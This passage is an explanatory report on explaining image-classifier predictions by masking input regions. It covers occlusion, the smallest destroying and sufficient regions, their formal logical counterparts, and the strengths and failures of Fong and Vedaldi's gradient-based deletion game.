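# The smallest destroying region: explaining predictions by masking parts of the input, and how it fails

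## Classifiers, saliency maps and occlusion

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "tabby cat" or "sports car", to a picture. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of constants learned from labelled pictures. Nobody can tell from those constants why a particular picture got its label. One family of methods investigates this by removing part of the picture, running the classifier again and checking whether the label changes. In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) used the term "smallest destroying region" for the smallest part of an image whose removal stops the classifier from giving its original answer with confidence. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) proposed searching for the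 same region and called the search the "deletion game".

Such experiments are still needed when a classifier is highly accurate. Dabkowski and Gal imagine a set of photographs in which polar bears are the only class that appears with snow. A classifier could label every polar bear in the test set correctly by detecting snow and ignoring the bear.

### From pixels to probabilities

One example is the eight-layer network studied in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013). Its input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with three numbers per pixel, 150,528 numbers in all. The first layer slides small learned filters, seven pixels on a side, across the image and passes on how strongly each filter responds at each place. Later layers do the same to the output of the layer before. This sliding operation is called convolution, which gives convolutional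 networks their name. The last layer has one output for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Zeiler and Fergus trained the network on 1.3 million of them.

The raw output for a class $c$ is its class score, $S_c$, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

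If a three-class classifier gives scores of 5 for "dog", 3 for "ball" and 1 for "car", the probability of "dog" is 0.87. Raising the score for "ball" to 6 lowers the probability of "dog" to 0.27, even though the scores for "dog" and "car" stay the same.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, generated images typical of a class by maximising its score rather than its probability, because an optimiser can raise a class's probability just by lowering the scores of the other classes. Similarly, if the probability of "dog" falls after an edit to the image, the edit may have removed evidence for a dog or added evidence for something else. Dabkowski and Gal track the softmax probability, as do Fong and Vedaldi, so their methods have this problem.

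### Gradients and saliency maps

The gradient of a class score with respect to the input is a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each number in the image. Each entry is the rate at which the score changes when that input value changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the whole list in one backward pass through the network.

A saliency map shows how much each part of the input matters to the model's output. Simonyan and colleagues made one from the gradient. At each pixel they took the absolute value of the gradient in the three colour channels, kept the largest, and displayed the result as a grey-scale image. The justification is that a smooth function is almost linear near a given image, so the score for class $c$ is $S_c(x) \approx w \cdot x + b$, where the weights $w$ are the gradient. A small change to a pixel with a large weight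 therefore changes the score a lot.

Fong and Vedaldi objected that this reading fails in the simplest case. The gradient of a linear classifier is $w$ for every image, so a photograph of a robin and a photograph of a blank wall get the same map. Deep networks are not linear, but Fong and Vedaldi think a remnant of this problem explains why gradient maps tend to be diffuse, with strong responses where there is no obvious information. The gradient describes the effect of small changes in pixel values. Someone who asks which part of the picture the answer depends on usually wants to know the effect of removing that part, which can be very different.

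### Covering one patch at a time

Zeiler and Fergus removed parts of the image by covering them with a grey square. Their occlusion test places the square, runs the classifier, records the probability of the correct class, then moves the square and repeats. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes the square moving from left to right and top to bottom in fixed steps. Plotting the probability for each position gives a heat map, and the places where the probability fell furthest are the ones that mattered most.

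In one of their photographs, of a pomeranian with a tennis ball, the label stayed "pomeranian" for most positions of the square. When the square hid the dog's face but not the ball, the label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest response in the fifth layer came from lettering on the bodywork, but the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. In a third picture, which contained several objects, the strongest fifth-layer response came from human faces, but the output depended on a dog. So part of the network can respond strongly to something that the output hardly depends on. The occlusion test shows this because it measures changes in the output.

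Zeiler and Fergus concluded that their model was locating the objects rather than relying on the surroundings. Their paper shows three images as evidence, which is weak support for a claim about a whole classifier but enough to illustrate what the test can reveal.

Occlusion takes more computing time than a gradient map because the network must run once for each position of the mask. A square mask 32 pixels wide, moved 8 pixels at a time over a 224-by-224-pixel image, has 25 positions in each direction, so it needs 625 runs, while a gradient map needs one backward pass.

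*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) places occlusion in a family of 26 methods that differ in three choices: how they remove features, which output they observe, and how they condense the results into an explanation. For the third, occlusion removes one feature at a time, which is a serious weakness when an image contains the same evidence twice.

Suppose a photograph shows two identical mugs, far apart, and either one alone is enough for the label "mug". Write $a$ and $b$ for the evidence from the left and right mug, each 1 when the mug is visible and 0 when the square covers it, and let the output be

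$$y = \min(1,\ a + b)$$

The output is 1 when both mugs are visible, and it stays at 1 when the square covers either mug alone. The finished heat map is therefore blank, as though neither mug affected the answer, even though covering both at once takes the output to 0. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) makes this point with a toy network of this kind and notes that the gradient fails on it too. As long as the inputs $a$ and $b$ add up to more than 1, a small change to either one doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero.

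With a real classifier, hiding one mug usually lowers the class's score, but after softmax the drop can be almost invisible. With two classes and a lead of 10 points, the winning class has a probability of 0.99995, and cutting the lead to 7 only lowers that to 0.999. A bigger square helps only if the two mugs are close enough for it to cover both, and it makes the map coarser everywhere else.

The remedy is to mask a whole region at once, including regions made of several separate pieces, and see how the prediction changes. Testing every possible region is infeasible. If an image is cut into a 7 by 7 grid, testing the patches one at a time takes 49 runs, but there are more than 500 trillion combinations of patches.

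The explanation also depends on whether a method searches for the smallest region to keep or the smallest region to remove. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) reports a test on images with two patches, either of which was enough to produce the same output. A method that searches for the smallest region to keep tended to mark one patch and leave the other unmarked. The marked patch is sufficient for the prediction, but it doesn't show everything the classifier can use. A search for the smallest region to remove has to include both patches, because the prediction stays the same if either one remains.

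### Masks and edited images

To search over regions one needs a way to write them down. A mask $m$ is a map with one value per pixel, or per patch, between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that the pixel stays and 0 means that it goes. Something has to stand in the gap, because a standard classifier needs a number at every input position, and the usual name for this replacement is the baseline, $b$. It may be black, grey, a blurred copy of the image, random noise or generated content. The edited image is then

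$$\tilde{x} = m \odot x + (1 - m) \odot b$$

where $x$ is the original image and $\odot$ stands for multiplication pixel by pixel. If a pixel has brightness 200 and the baseline there is 120, a mask value of 1 leaves it at 200, a value of 0 sets it to 120, and a value of 0.25 gives 0.25 × 200 + 0.75 × 120 = 140. The grey square of the occlusion test is the special case in which the mask is 0 inside the square and 1 outside it, with grey as the baseline.

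Allowing mask values between 0 and 1 lets the mask change smoothly. The classifier's output can then change smoothly too, so a gradient can guide the search. These intermediate values have no natural meaning as removal, since a pixel is either there or not.

Sources differ on whether the mask is high or low on the important region. Dabkowski and Gal use the same formula for the edited image, but their saliency map is high on the important region, so they replace $m$ with $1 - m$ before they test removal. In this report, the mask is always 0 on the destroying region.

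### Adversarial examples and unfamiliar inputs

An adversarial example is an ordinary input with a small change chosen to make the classifier give a wrong answer. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term and showed that the change can be too faint for a person to notice.

Changes picked by an optimiser can reduce a classifier's accuracy far more than random noise does. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, and a classifier still got 51% right. Optimised changes with less than a tenth of that noise's standard deviation reduced accuracy to zero.

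Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs only a linear score. If each of $n$ input values is shifted by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, every shift raises the score. The total change is $\epsilon$ times $n$ times the average size of a weight. With 150,528 inputs and $\epsilon = 0.007$, the score rises by about 1,050 times that average. A shift of 0.007 per value, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, changed the label that GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, gave to a photograph.

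Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that convolutional networks with random weights also have this weakness, so it does not depend on training. The proof makes mild assumptions, including a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions. For an input with $d$ values, a change of order $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the input's length is enough, and a single gradient step finds it. This matters for masks because an optimiser chooses their values too, and a mask with a separate value at every pixel gives it a great deal of freedom.

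The data distribution is the probability distribution from which the training examples come. Nobody can write it down for photographs, but it makes a dog on a lawn far more likely than a dog whose head is replaced by a flat grey square.

An input is off-manifold, or out-of-distribution, if it is unlike the model's training data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues that the altered inputs used in removal-based explanations are generally out-of-distribution, because they contain values that never occur in training.

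Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give a simple example in which a model has two inputs that are always equal in the data. Replacing either input of the example (1, 1) with zero gives (1, 0) or (0, 1), which never occur in the data. Training examples do not directly constrain the model's output at such points, so a change in the output may reflect how unusual the edited input is as much as the loss of the removed part. Errors caused by how missing regions are represented are called missingness bias.

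### Two measures of localisation

Researchers often score saliency maps against boxes or outlines that people have drawn around the objects. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the pointing game, in which only the highest point of the map counts. It is a hit if it lies on an object of the named class and a miss otherwise. Accuracy is the fraction of hits, calculated for each class and then averaged over classes. Zhang and colleagues allowed a margin of 15 pixels around each object, to be fair to methods that produce very coarse maps.

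Localisation error also depends on how well the map captures the extent of the object. The evaluator keeps the part of the map above some threshold, draws the tightest box around it, and compares this with the true box. The box is right if the area the two share is more than half of the area they cover together. Localisation error is the percentage of images on which the box is wrong. If both boxes are 100 by 100 pixels and one is shifted sideways by 50, half of each box overlaps the other, but the box is still wrong because they share only 5,000 pixels out of a combined 15,000. With a shift of 30, they share 7,000 out of 13,000, and the box is right.

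Each measure needs its own baseline, because photographers tend to put things in the middle. Always pointing at the centre scores 69.5% in the pointing game on PASCAL VOC07, a standard set of annotated photographs, and 27.7% on COCO, another set with more crowded scenes. On ImageNet, Dabkowski and Gal found that a central box covering half the image, drawn without using a classifier, has a localisation error of 46.3%, lower than two of the published methods in their comparison.

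A more basic limitation is that the boxes mark where the object is, but a classifier may be using something else. An accurate saliency map for the polar bear classifier that detects snow would highlight the snow and fail both tests.

The two measures can also rank methods in opposite orders. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of their method on GoogLeNet. The version that usually highlights only the most distinctive part of an object scored higher in the pointing game on VOC07 (85.1% against 79.3%) but had a higher localisation error on ImageNet (57.0% against 38.7%).

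## What the smallest destroying region is

Dabkowski and Gal defined the smallest destroying region alongside the smallest sufficient region, the smallest part of an image that "alone allows a confident classification". The test for a destroying region removes it from the image, and the test for a sufficient region removes everything else. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) uses the names "smallest deletion region" and "smallest supporting region" for the same pair.

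### Threshold or price

Divide the image into units, which may be pixels or larger patches, and let $I$ be the set of all of them. Write $f(K)$ for the probability of the original class when only the units in $K$ are visible and the baseline fills the rest. If $R$ is the set of removed units and $|R|$ is their number, the smallest destroying region solves

$$\min_{R \subseteq I} |R| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(I \setminus R) < \tau$$

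where $\tau$ is the threshold below which the classification no longer counts as confident. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest set $S$ with $f(S) \geq \tau$.

The penalised form has no threshold. It charges a price $\lambda$ for every removed unit and adds the total to the score:

$$\min_{R \subseteq I} \; f(I \setminus R) + \lambda |R|$$

Fong and Vedaldi use this form for the deletion game. Their mask can take any value between 0 and 1, so $|R|$ becomes the sum of $1 - m$ over all pixels.

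Every solution of the penalised problem also solves the constrained one, for a threshold just above the score it reaches, because a smaller region that brought the score equally low would have a lower total. But some solutions of the constrained problem don't solve the penalised one at any penalty. Suppose the original probability is 0.95, removing the best single unit lowers it to 0.65, and removing the best pair lowers it to 0.05. With a threshold of 0.7, the single unit solves the constrained problem. It never solves the penalised problem, because removing one unit gives a lower total than removing none only if the penalty per unit is below 0.30, and a lower total than removing two only if the penalty is above 0.60.

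The choice of threshold, or of the penalty on region size, can greatly affect the result. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) counts a region as sufficient if the classifier's top label stays the same, and adds a minimum confidence as an option. In one example, ResNet50, a convolutional network, recognises a washbasin in a photograph with a confidence of 0.6. A very small set of pixels is enough to keep that label, but with a confidence of only 0.04, which can still be the highest among 1,000 classes. Any minimum confidence above 0.04 would rule this region out.

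The user also chooses the unit of removal. Some methods use a regular grid and others use superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. A superpixel that covers half the sky and one that covers an eye both count as one unit, so the region with the fewest superpixels may not have the smallest area. The user must then pick a baseline, and a different baseline can give a different region.

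"Smallest" also has two meanings in this literature. It can mean that the region has the fewest units, or only that none of its units is superfluous. Suppose a classifier needs unit A and at least one of B and C. Removing either A alone or B and C together destroys the answer. Neither set contains a superfluous unit, but only the first has the fewest units. Kelly and Chockler use the weaker meaning, as does most of the work on formal explanation described below.

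### The place of the method among removal methods

Covert and colleagues treat all of these problems as ways to summarise one function, which gives the model's output for every possible set of visible features. Four regions give only 16 sets, which could be listed in full, but the list for 49 patches would be too long to read, so each method condenses it. Occlusion reduces it to one number per feature. The deletion game picks out a single set, which Covert and colleagues call a "low-value subset" because the output is low once that set is removed.

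Fong and Vedaldi's method is the only one of the 26 in the framework with this summary. Six others look for a "high-value subset", which corresponds to the sufficient region. Dabkowski and Gal's method has its own category, "partitioned subsets", because it scores both parts of the divided input at once.

Covert and colleagues trace the principle behind all 26 methods to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that differ in only one circumstance. An edited photograph and its original meet that condition only if the edit removes something and adds nothing.

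### Four regions, two models

Two classifiers are given a photograph divided into four regions, A, B, C and D, and both ignore C and D. One needs either A or B to predict the original class, and the other needs both. Their probabilities for that class might be as follows.

| Visible regions | Needs A or B | Needs A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| A without B | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B without A | 0.95 | 0.05 |
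| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the smallest destroying region for the classifier that needs A or B is A and B together, since either one is enough to preserve the answer. A alone and B alone are its two smallest sufficient regions. For the classifier that needs both, removing either one destroys the answer, so A alone and B alone are the smallest destroying regions, and only the pair is sufficient.

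The two classifiers can differ by a single number. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) gives a one-neuron network that answers yes when $x_1 + x_2 - 0.5$ is above zero. With inputs of 0 or 1, it computes "$x_1$ or $x_2$". Changing the 0.5 to 1.5 makes it compute "$x_1$ and $x_2$".

The smallest destroying region need not be unique or include all the evidence. When the classifier needs both regions A and B, a search can correctly return A alone, and the map then leaves B unmarked even though B matters just as much. The destroying region does include all the evidence when the pieces are substitutes for each other, as in the photograph with two mugs, while the sufficient region does so when the pieces only work together. With a new photograph, we don't know in advance which case applies.

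In the penalised form, the result also depends on $\lambda$, the penalty for each region removed. For the classifier that needs either A or B, removing both lowers the score by 0.90 and adds a penalty of $2\lambda$, so it is worthwhile only if $\lambda$ is below 0.45. For the classifier that needs both, removing one region lowers the score by the same amount but adds a penalty of only $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.6$, the search therefore marks one region for the classifier that needs both and none for the classifier that needs either one.

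### Several regions in real photographs

Dabkowski and Gal illustrate the difference between the two regions with a photograph of seals. The sufficient region is very small and shows one seal, including parts of its face with whiskers. They think even a person would find it hard to recognise what remains, but the classifier is over 90% confident that it is a seal. The destroying region is much larger and removes all the evidence for seals, as one would expect if any one of several animals were enough for the classification. This is only one photograph, and neither region is certain to be the smallest because both were found by an approximate search.

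Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, counted sufficient regions on a larger scale. They divided each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images into a 7 by 7 grid and searched for minimal sets of patches that kept the confidence of VGG, a convolutional network, to at least 90% of its confidence on the full image. For about 80% of the images, ten or fewer patches were enough, or at most about a fifth of the image.

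Many images had more than one such set. In their widest search, Shitole and colleagues found at least two sets with no patch in common for about 18% of images. When they allowed the sets to share one patch, about 31% of images had between two and five. The paper gives averages of roughly two and five sets per image, but these are too high to match the percentages, so the exact frequency is unclear. The true numbers may be higher because a limited search can miss sets. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) applies the same search to superpixels, with ResNet50 as an example, and collects as many minimal sufficient sets per image as it can find.

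Shitole and colleagues suggest describing a classification as a list of alternative groups of patches, where any one group is enough if all its patches are present. In one of their examples, VGG recognises a goldfinch with high confidence from any of three different regions. Destroying the answer requires removing at least one patch from every group, so destroying regions can be large even when sufficient regions are small.

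The evidence also depends on the classifier. Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018), in *Classifier-Agnostic Saliency Map Extraction*, imagine a dataset in which every image is two identical copies side by side. One classifier uses only the left copy and another only the right, and they are equally accurate. The destroying region for each lies entirely in the half it uses. Żołna and colleagues think two equally good classifiers are unlikely to use completely separate parts of an ordinary photograph. They still regard the dependence on the classifier as a defect, because they want a map of everything that any classifier could use, for example in medical images. But it is the correct result for someone who wants to know what one particular classifier depends on.

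### One region for both purposes

Dabkowski and Gal would like a single region that is both sufficient and destroying, because they think it would be the most informative. In the notation of Covert and colleagues, adapted slightly, such a method looks for the set $S$ that maximises

$$f(S) - \gamma f(I \setminus S) - \lambda |S|$$

The first term rewards a high score when only $S$ is visible, the second, weighted by $\gamma$, penalises a high score when $S$ is removed, and the third penalises larger regions. In the four-region example, the smallest region that passes both tests is A and B together, for both classifiers. The map now shows all the evidence, but no longer shows whether the classifier needs both regions or whether either one is enough.

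Even a region that passes both tests can omit evidence. Suppose the classifier needs either A and B, or C and D. Then A, B and C together are sufficient, and removing them leaves only D, which isn't enough. No smaller set passes both tests, but D is missing from the map even though it has the same role as the other three.

Kelly and Chockler call a minimal region that is both sufficient and destroying a "complete explanation", and *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) adopts the idea for medical images. Kelly and Chockler measured such regions on three classifiers and three sets of photographs, with zero as the baseline. The average sufficient region took up about 4% of the image, compared with about 53% for a region that was also destroying and reproduced the original confidence. Some of the extra pixels only adjust the confidence, so the difference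 doesn't measure how many more pixels are needed to destroy the answer. The 4% average does show that the tiny sufficient region in the seal photograph is not unusual.

### Why the two regions should overlap

A destroying region and a sufficient region can look very different, but under one assumption they always share at least one unit. The assumption is that revealing more of the image never lowers the score:

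$$f(K) \leq f(K') \quad \text{whenever } K \subseteq K'$$

Suppose that $S$ is sufficient, so $f(S) \geq \tau$, that $R$ is destroying, so $f(I \setminus R) < \tau$, and that they do not overlap. Then all of $S$ is still visible after we remove $R$, so $S$ is contained in $I \setminus R$, and by the assumption $f(I \setminus R) \geq f(S) \geq \tau$. This contradicts the premise that $R$ is destroying, so the two regions must overlap.

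The proof uses the same baseline for both regions, and the score that counts as destroyed must be lower than the score that counts as sufficient. Otherwise, as in the washbasin example, a region that is sufficient at a confidence of 0.04 can remain fully visible while the confidence falls below 0.5. The proof also implies that a unit whose removal alone destroys the answer belongs to every sufficient region.

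Real classifiers do not always satisfy the assumption, because revealing some parts of an image lowers the score for the class. When Fong and Vedaldi blurred the back bumper of a truck, which another saliency method had highlighted as important, the probability of the correct class rose from 0.717 to 0.850. The bumper may have been evidence against "truck", or evidence for a rival class that took up some of the total probability.

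Kelly and Chockler found a more extreme case in a photograph that ResNet50 labels "ladybug". A small set of its pixels is sufficient for that label, but adding as few as 10 or 20 more pixels from the photograph to that set changes the label to "adolescent newt".

An example shows how this breaks the proof. Suppose A and B each add 2 points to the score of a class, D subtracts 3, and C adds nothing. The classifier gives the label if the total is above zero. The full image scores 1, so it gets the label. A alone scores 2, so A is sufficient. Removing B lowers the total to −1, so B is destroying, even though it doesn't overlap A. This can happen because the sufficiency test for A also removed D, the evidence against the class. When D is present, A's 2 points are not enough to outweigh it without B's.

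### Any replacement at all

The tests so far use one baseline, chosen in advance. Formal explainability, a field in which researchers describe a model in logic and prove statements about it, covers every possible replacement. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) introduced the abductive explanation, the field's counterpart of the sufficient region. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) formally defined the contrastive explanation, the counterpart of the destroying region.

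Let $x$ be the original input, $c$ its label and $\kappa(z)$ the label the model gives to any other input $z$. In the form that Marques-Silva uses, a set of features $Y$ meets the contrastive condition if

$$\exists z: \; z_i = x_i \text{ for all } i \notin Y, \text{ and } \kappa(z) \neq c$$

That is, some choice of values inside $Y$ changes the label while everything outside $Y$ stays the same. A set $X$ meets the abductive condition if

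$$\forall z: \; \text{if } z_i = x_i \text{ for all } i \in X, \text{ then } \kappa(z) = c$$

Here the label stays the same whatever values the other features take. An explanation of either kind must also contain no superfluous feature.

A region whose removal changes the label also meets the contrastive condition, because the baseline is one of the replacement values that condition allows. The smallest contrastive explanation is therefore never larger than the smallest region whose removal changes the label, and it can be much smaller. The abductive condition is stricter than sufficiency, because the label has to stay the same under every replacement, not just one.

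Ignatiev and colleagues tried the contrastive definition on small images of handwritten digits. Their classifier, an ensemble of 100 decision trees, had to distinguish real digits from fakes made by a generative network. For a real "6", changing one of its 784 pixels was often enough to change the answer, and many of these pixels were near the edge of the image. The fakes often had a few grey pixels there and real digits rarely did, so the classifier had learned to use grey edge pixels as a sign of a fake.

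This is a useful discovery about the classifier, but ordinary removal could have missed it, because replacing a black edge pixel with a black baseline changes nothing. Turning the pixel grey changes the answer by adding evidence for "fake". With colour photographs and neural networks, the permitted replacements also include adversarial changes, so a tiny contrastive explanation may show that a classifier is easy to fool at those pixels rather than that it normally relies on them.

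In exchange, the formal definitions guarantee the overlap for every model, including those in which some features count against the class. By the contrastive condition, some change to the features in a contrastive explanation $Y$ alone gives a different label. If an abductive explanation $X$ shared no feature with $Y$, that change would leave all of $X$ at its original values, and the abductive condition would require the label to stay $c$, which is a contradiction. Marques-Silva points out that enlarging a set can never make it fail either condition, whatever the model, so the property that the earlier proof had to assume follows from the definitions.

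Building on Raymond Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faulty systems, Ignatiev and colleagues proved the stronger result that the contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the abductive ones, and vice versa. A hitting set contains at least one member of every set in a collection. If a classifier needs either C alone or A and B together, its abductive explanations are {C} and {A, B}. Taking one member from each gives the contrastive explanations, {A, C} and {B, C}. A complete list of one kind therefore determines the other. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) uses this to find minimum explanations of neural networks, because it is often quicker to compute the contrastive examples first.

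Kelly and Chockler argue that these logical methods need assumptions about the model that image classifiers don't satisfy, and propose a compromise that keeps a fixed baseline but requires a sufficient region to preserve the label whichever other pixels are visible. The region in the ladybug photograph fails this test, because adding a few pixels changes the label. A region that passes must overlap every destroying region, because otherwise removing the destroying region would change the label while the passing region was still fully visible. Their software ranks the pixels and adds or removes them in that order instead of checking every combination, so a region it returns could still fail to preserve the label when some untested combination of pixels is visible.

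## Finding a mask by gradient descent

Gradient descent can search for a region if mask values can vary continuously between 0 and 1. It starts from some mask, computes how a slight change in each value would affect the objective, moves every value a little in the direction that lowers the objective, and repeats. One backward pass through the network computes all these effects, however many values the mask has. Fong and Vedaldi solved the deletion game this way in 2017. Later methods mostly change the objective, how they represent the mask, or how they choose each step.

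### The deletion game step by step

Write $f(m)$ for the probability of the original class when the classifier sees the image edited with mask $m$. In this notation, the penalised form of the problem is

$$\min_{m} \; f(m) + \lambda_1 \sum_i (1 - m_i), \qquad 0 \leq m_i \leq 1$$

If the mask mixes a pixel's original brightness $x_i$ with a baseline $b_i$, the slope of the first term is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial m_i} = (x_i - b_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \tilde{x}_i}$$

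The first factor is how much removal changes the pixel, and the second is the ordinary gradient, computed at the edited image $\tilde{x}$. A patch of clear sky looks the same after blurring, so the first factor is close to zero there. Only the size penalty then acts on that part of the mask, so the patch stays in the image.

With a black baseline and nothing removed, the slope of the score with respect to the mask is the gradient multiplied by the image. For a linear classifier this is $w_i x_i$, which differs between an image of a robin and one of a blank wall, so it avoids Fong and Vedaldi's objection to plain gradient maps.

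Fong and Vedaldi's mask is a 28 by 28 grid of numbers, each covering 8 by 8 pixels. The search starts from a disc in the middle of the image. According to *Supplementary Materials for "Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation"*, they increase the disc's radius 5 pixels at a time and take the smallest disc whose removal closes at least 99% of the gap between the original probability and the probability for a fully blurred image. If no disc up to a radius of 175 pixels is enough, the search starts with the whole image removed. They also tried random values and masks filled with 0, 0.5 or 1, but the disc worked best. The starting mask has usually destroyed the prediction already, so much of the search consists of restoring pixels that didn't need to be removed.

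The search then takes 300 steps. In each one, the program enlarges the mask to 224 by 224 pixels and smooths it, edits the image, runs GoogLeNet forwards and backwards, and updates the 784 values. It uses Adam, a form of gradient descent that scales each value's steps by the size of that value's own past gradients. The full objective has two additions:

$$\min_{m} \; \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[f_\tau(m)\right] + \lambda_1 \sum_i (1 - m_i) + \lambda_2 \sum_i \|\nabla m_i\|^3$$

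Here $\lambda_1$ is 0.0001 and $\lambda_2$ is 0.01. The first term averages the probability over jitter, Fong and Vedaldi's name for random shifts $\tau$ of up to three pixels between the image and the mask. The last term is a total-variation penalty on differences between neighbouring cells. The jitter and the penalty both discourage masks that exploit quirks of the network.

Removal here means blurring. The published formula seems to contain a slip, because it sets the blur width at each pixel to $\sigma_0 m$, which is greatest where the mask is 1, whereas the paper's formulas for a constant colour and for noise leave a pixel unchanged at 1. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) sets the width to $\sigma_{\max}(1 - m)$, which matches the convention used here. With the 2017 maximum of 10 pixels, this gives a width of 0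 at a mask value of 1, 7.5 pixels at 0.25, and 10 pixels at 0.

### How little the size penalty weighs

With a penalty of 0.0001 per cell, removing a fifth of the 784 cells adds a total penalty of about 0.016, and removing all of them adds 0.078. By comparison, the probability can fall by as much as 1.

Suppose the original probability is 0.9. Ignoring the smoothness term, blurring the entire image lowers the objective from 0.9 to about 0.08. A mask that destroys the answer by blurring only a fifth of the image lowers it to about 0.016. So a search can achieve more than nine tenths of the possible improvement by blurring the whole image, and finding a small region lowers the objective by only about 0.06 more.

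The objective also rewards removing cells long after the label has changed. Lowering the probability from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces the objective by 0.009, which offsets the penalty for removing 90 more cells, or more than a tenth of the image. Under the constrained definition with a threshold of 0.5, removing those cells would be unnecessary. The 2017 mask is therefore closer to the smallest region whose removal eliminates nearly all of the probability, which can be considerably larger than the smallest region whose removal stops the classifier from giving its answer with confidence.

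Adam partly makes up for the low weight on the size penalty. If a cell has never affected the probability, only the size penalty acts on it. Adam scales the steps to that cell's own gradients, so the cell returns to 1 almost as fast with a low weight as with a high one.

The smoothness term can matter more than the size term. A sharp edge, where the mask jumps from 1 to 0 between neighbouring cells, adds 0.01 to the objective for each cell along its length, as much as removing 100 cells. If the mask falls in four equal steps instead, it adds 4 × 0.25³ × 0.01, or about 0.0006, as much as removing six cells. Soft-edged blobs therefore have a lower penalty, and small or thin regions have a high penalty for their size because they have so much edge.

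### What the 2017 masks showed

In a photograph of the class "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon, though one might expect the jar of sauce to matter more. Fong and Vedaldi then blurred each object by hand and found that hiding the spoon lowered the class's probability more than hiding the jar. They suggest that ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars, which seemed true of the images they looked at. They checked this explanation only casually, but the effect of the blurring is direct evidence that the network was using the spoon.

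They also tested a hunch that animals' faces matter more than their feet. They took 3,558 ImageNet images from 76 animal classes in which people had marked visible eyes and feet, and averaged the mask in a 5 by 5 window around each mark. In all 76 classes the mask was lower at the eyes, so the search had removed eyes more thoroughly than feet. The average mask value at the feet was 3.82 times that at the eyes for tigers, but only 1.07 times for bison. Part of the difference may come from the starting disc, since feet tend to be nearer the edge of a photograph than faces.

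To check that the masks were small, Fong and Vedaldi drew the tightest box around the part of each saliency map above a cut-off, blurred the box, and recorded how far the probability fell. They varied the cut-off and kept the smallest box that achieved a given drop. For drops of 80%, 90%, 95% and 99%, their masks gave smaller boxes on average than any other method compared. The test favours their method somewhat, because it uses the same network and the same kind of removal as the search. It also compares the masks only with other saliency maps, so a smaller destroying region could still exist.

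As a second check, Fong and Vedaldi smoothed the finished masks further and made them binary, so that each part of the image was either kept or removed entirely. They applied these masks to 5,000 images, replacing the removed region with blur, noise or a constant colour. The class probability fell quickly with all three as the removed region grew, so the result did not depend entirely on blurring or on the fine detail of the mask.

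Fong and Vedaldi also trained a second network to distinguish masks made for clean images from masks made for adversarial ones, which it did with 93.6% accuracy. For 40.64% of 5,000 adversarial images, applying the mask restored the original classifier's top prediction for the clean image.

The method did worse at locating whole objects. With the default settings, its error on ImageNet was between 46.0% and 48.4%, depending on how the evaluator turned the map into a box. This was no real improvement on the 46.3% that Dabkowski and Gal measured for a central box drawn without a classifier. Fong and Vedaldi reduced the error to between 43.1% and 44.0% by suppressing the five most probable classes together and raising the size penalty tenfold, but the best method in their comparison had an error of 38.7%.

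In the pointing game on about 20,000 COCO images, the masks scored 37.5%, compared with 27.9% for always pointing at the centre and 44.5% for ordinary occlusion. The masks often missed very small objects, which Fong and Vedaldi attribute to the size and smoothness penalties. They hadn't expected high scores, because the deletion game is meant to find a minimal part of an object, or a misleading association such as the spoon, and the tests don't reward either.

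One comparison suggests that the optimisation was also at fault. Fong and Vedaldi blurred 784 discs of random size and position, took the 10% that lowered the score most, and pointed at the centre of the smallest disc in that group. This crude search for a small destroying region used no gradients and scored 42.3%, almost five points more than the optimised mask. They concluded that the principle was sound even if their implementation performed poorly on this task.

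Fong and Vedaldi list other failures. Some masks covered only a small part of the object, and one made for a picket fence highlighted grass. The search was numerically unstable on several networks for a photograph of a holster that even a person would find hard to make out.

### Fixing the area in advance

The 2017 objective adds up a probability, an area and a measure of roughness. Fong and colleagues object that these quantities are not commensurable. Nothing determines how much area a given drop in probability is worth, so different penalty settings produce different masks with no clear way to compare them. Their alternative is to choose the area first and then look for the mask with the greatest effect. In the preservation form, which looks for a sufficient region, the problem is

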